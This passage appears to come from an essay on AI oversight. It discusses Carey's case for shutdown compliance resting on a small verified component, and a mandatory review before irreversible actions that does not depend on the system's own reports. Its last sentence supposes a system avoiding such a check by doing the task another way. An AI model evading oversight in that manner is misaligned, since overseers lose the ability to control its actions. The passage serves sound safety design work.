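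Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown orders under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works even if the rest of the software contains errors. The equivalent for self-flagging is a check that happens whatever the system reports, such as a mandatory review before an irreversible action. Like the shutdown order, the check protects people only if the system cannot avoid it by doing the task another way.
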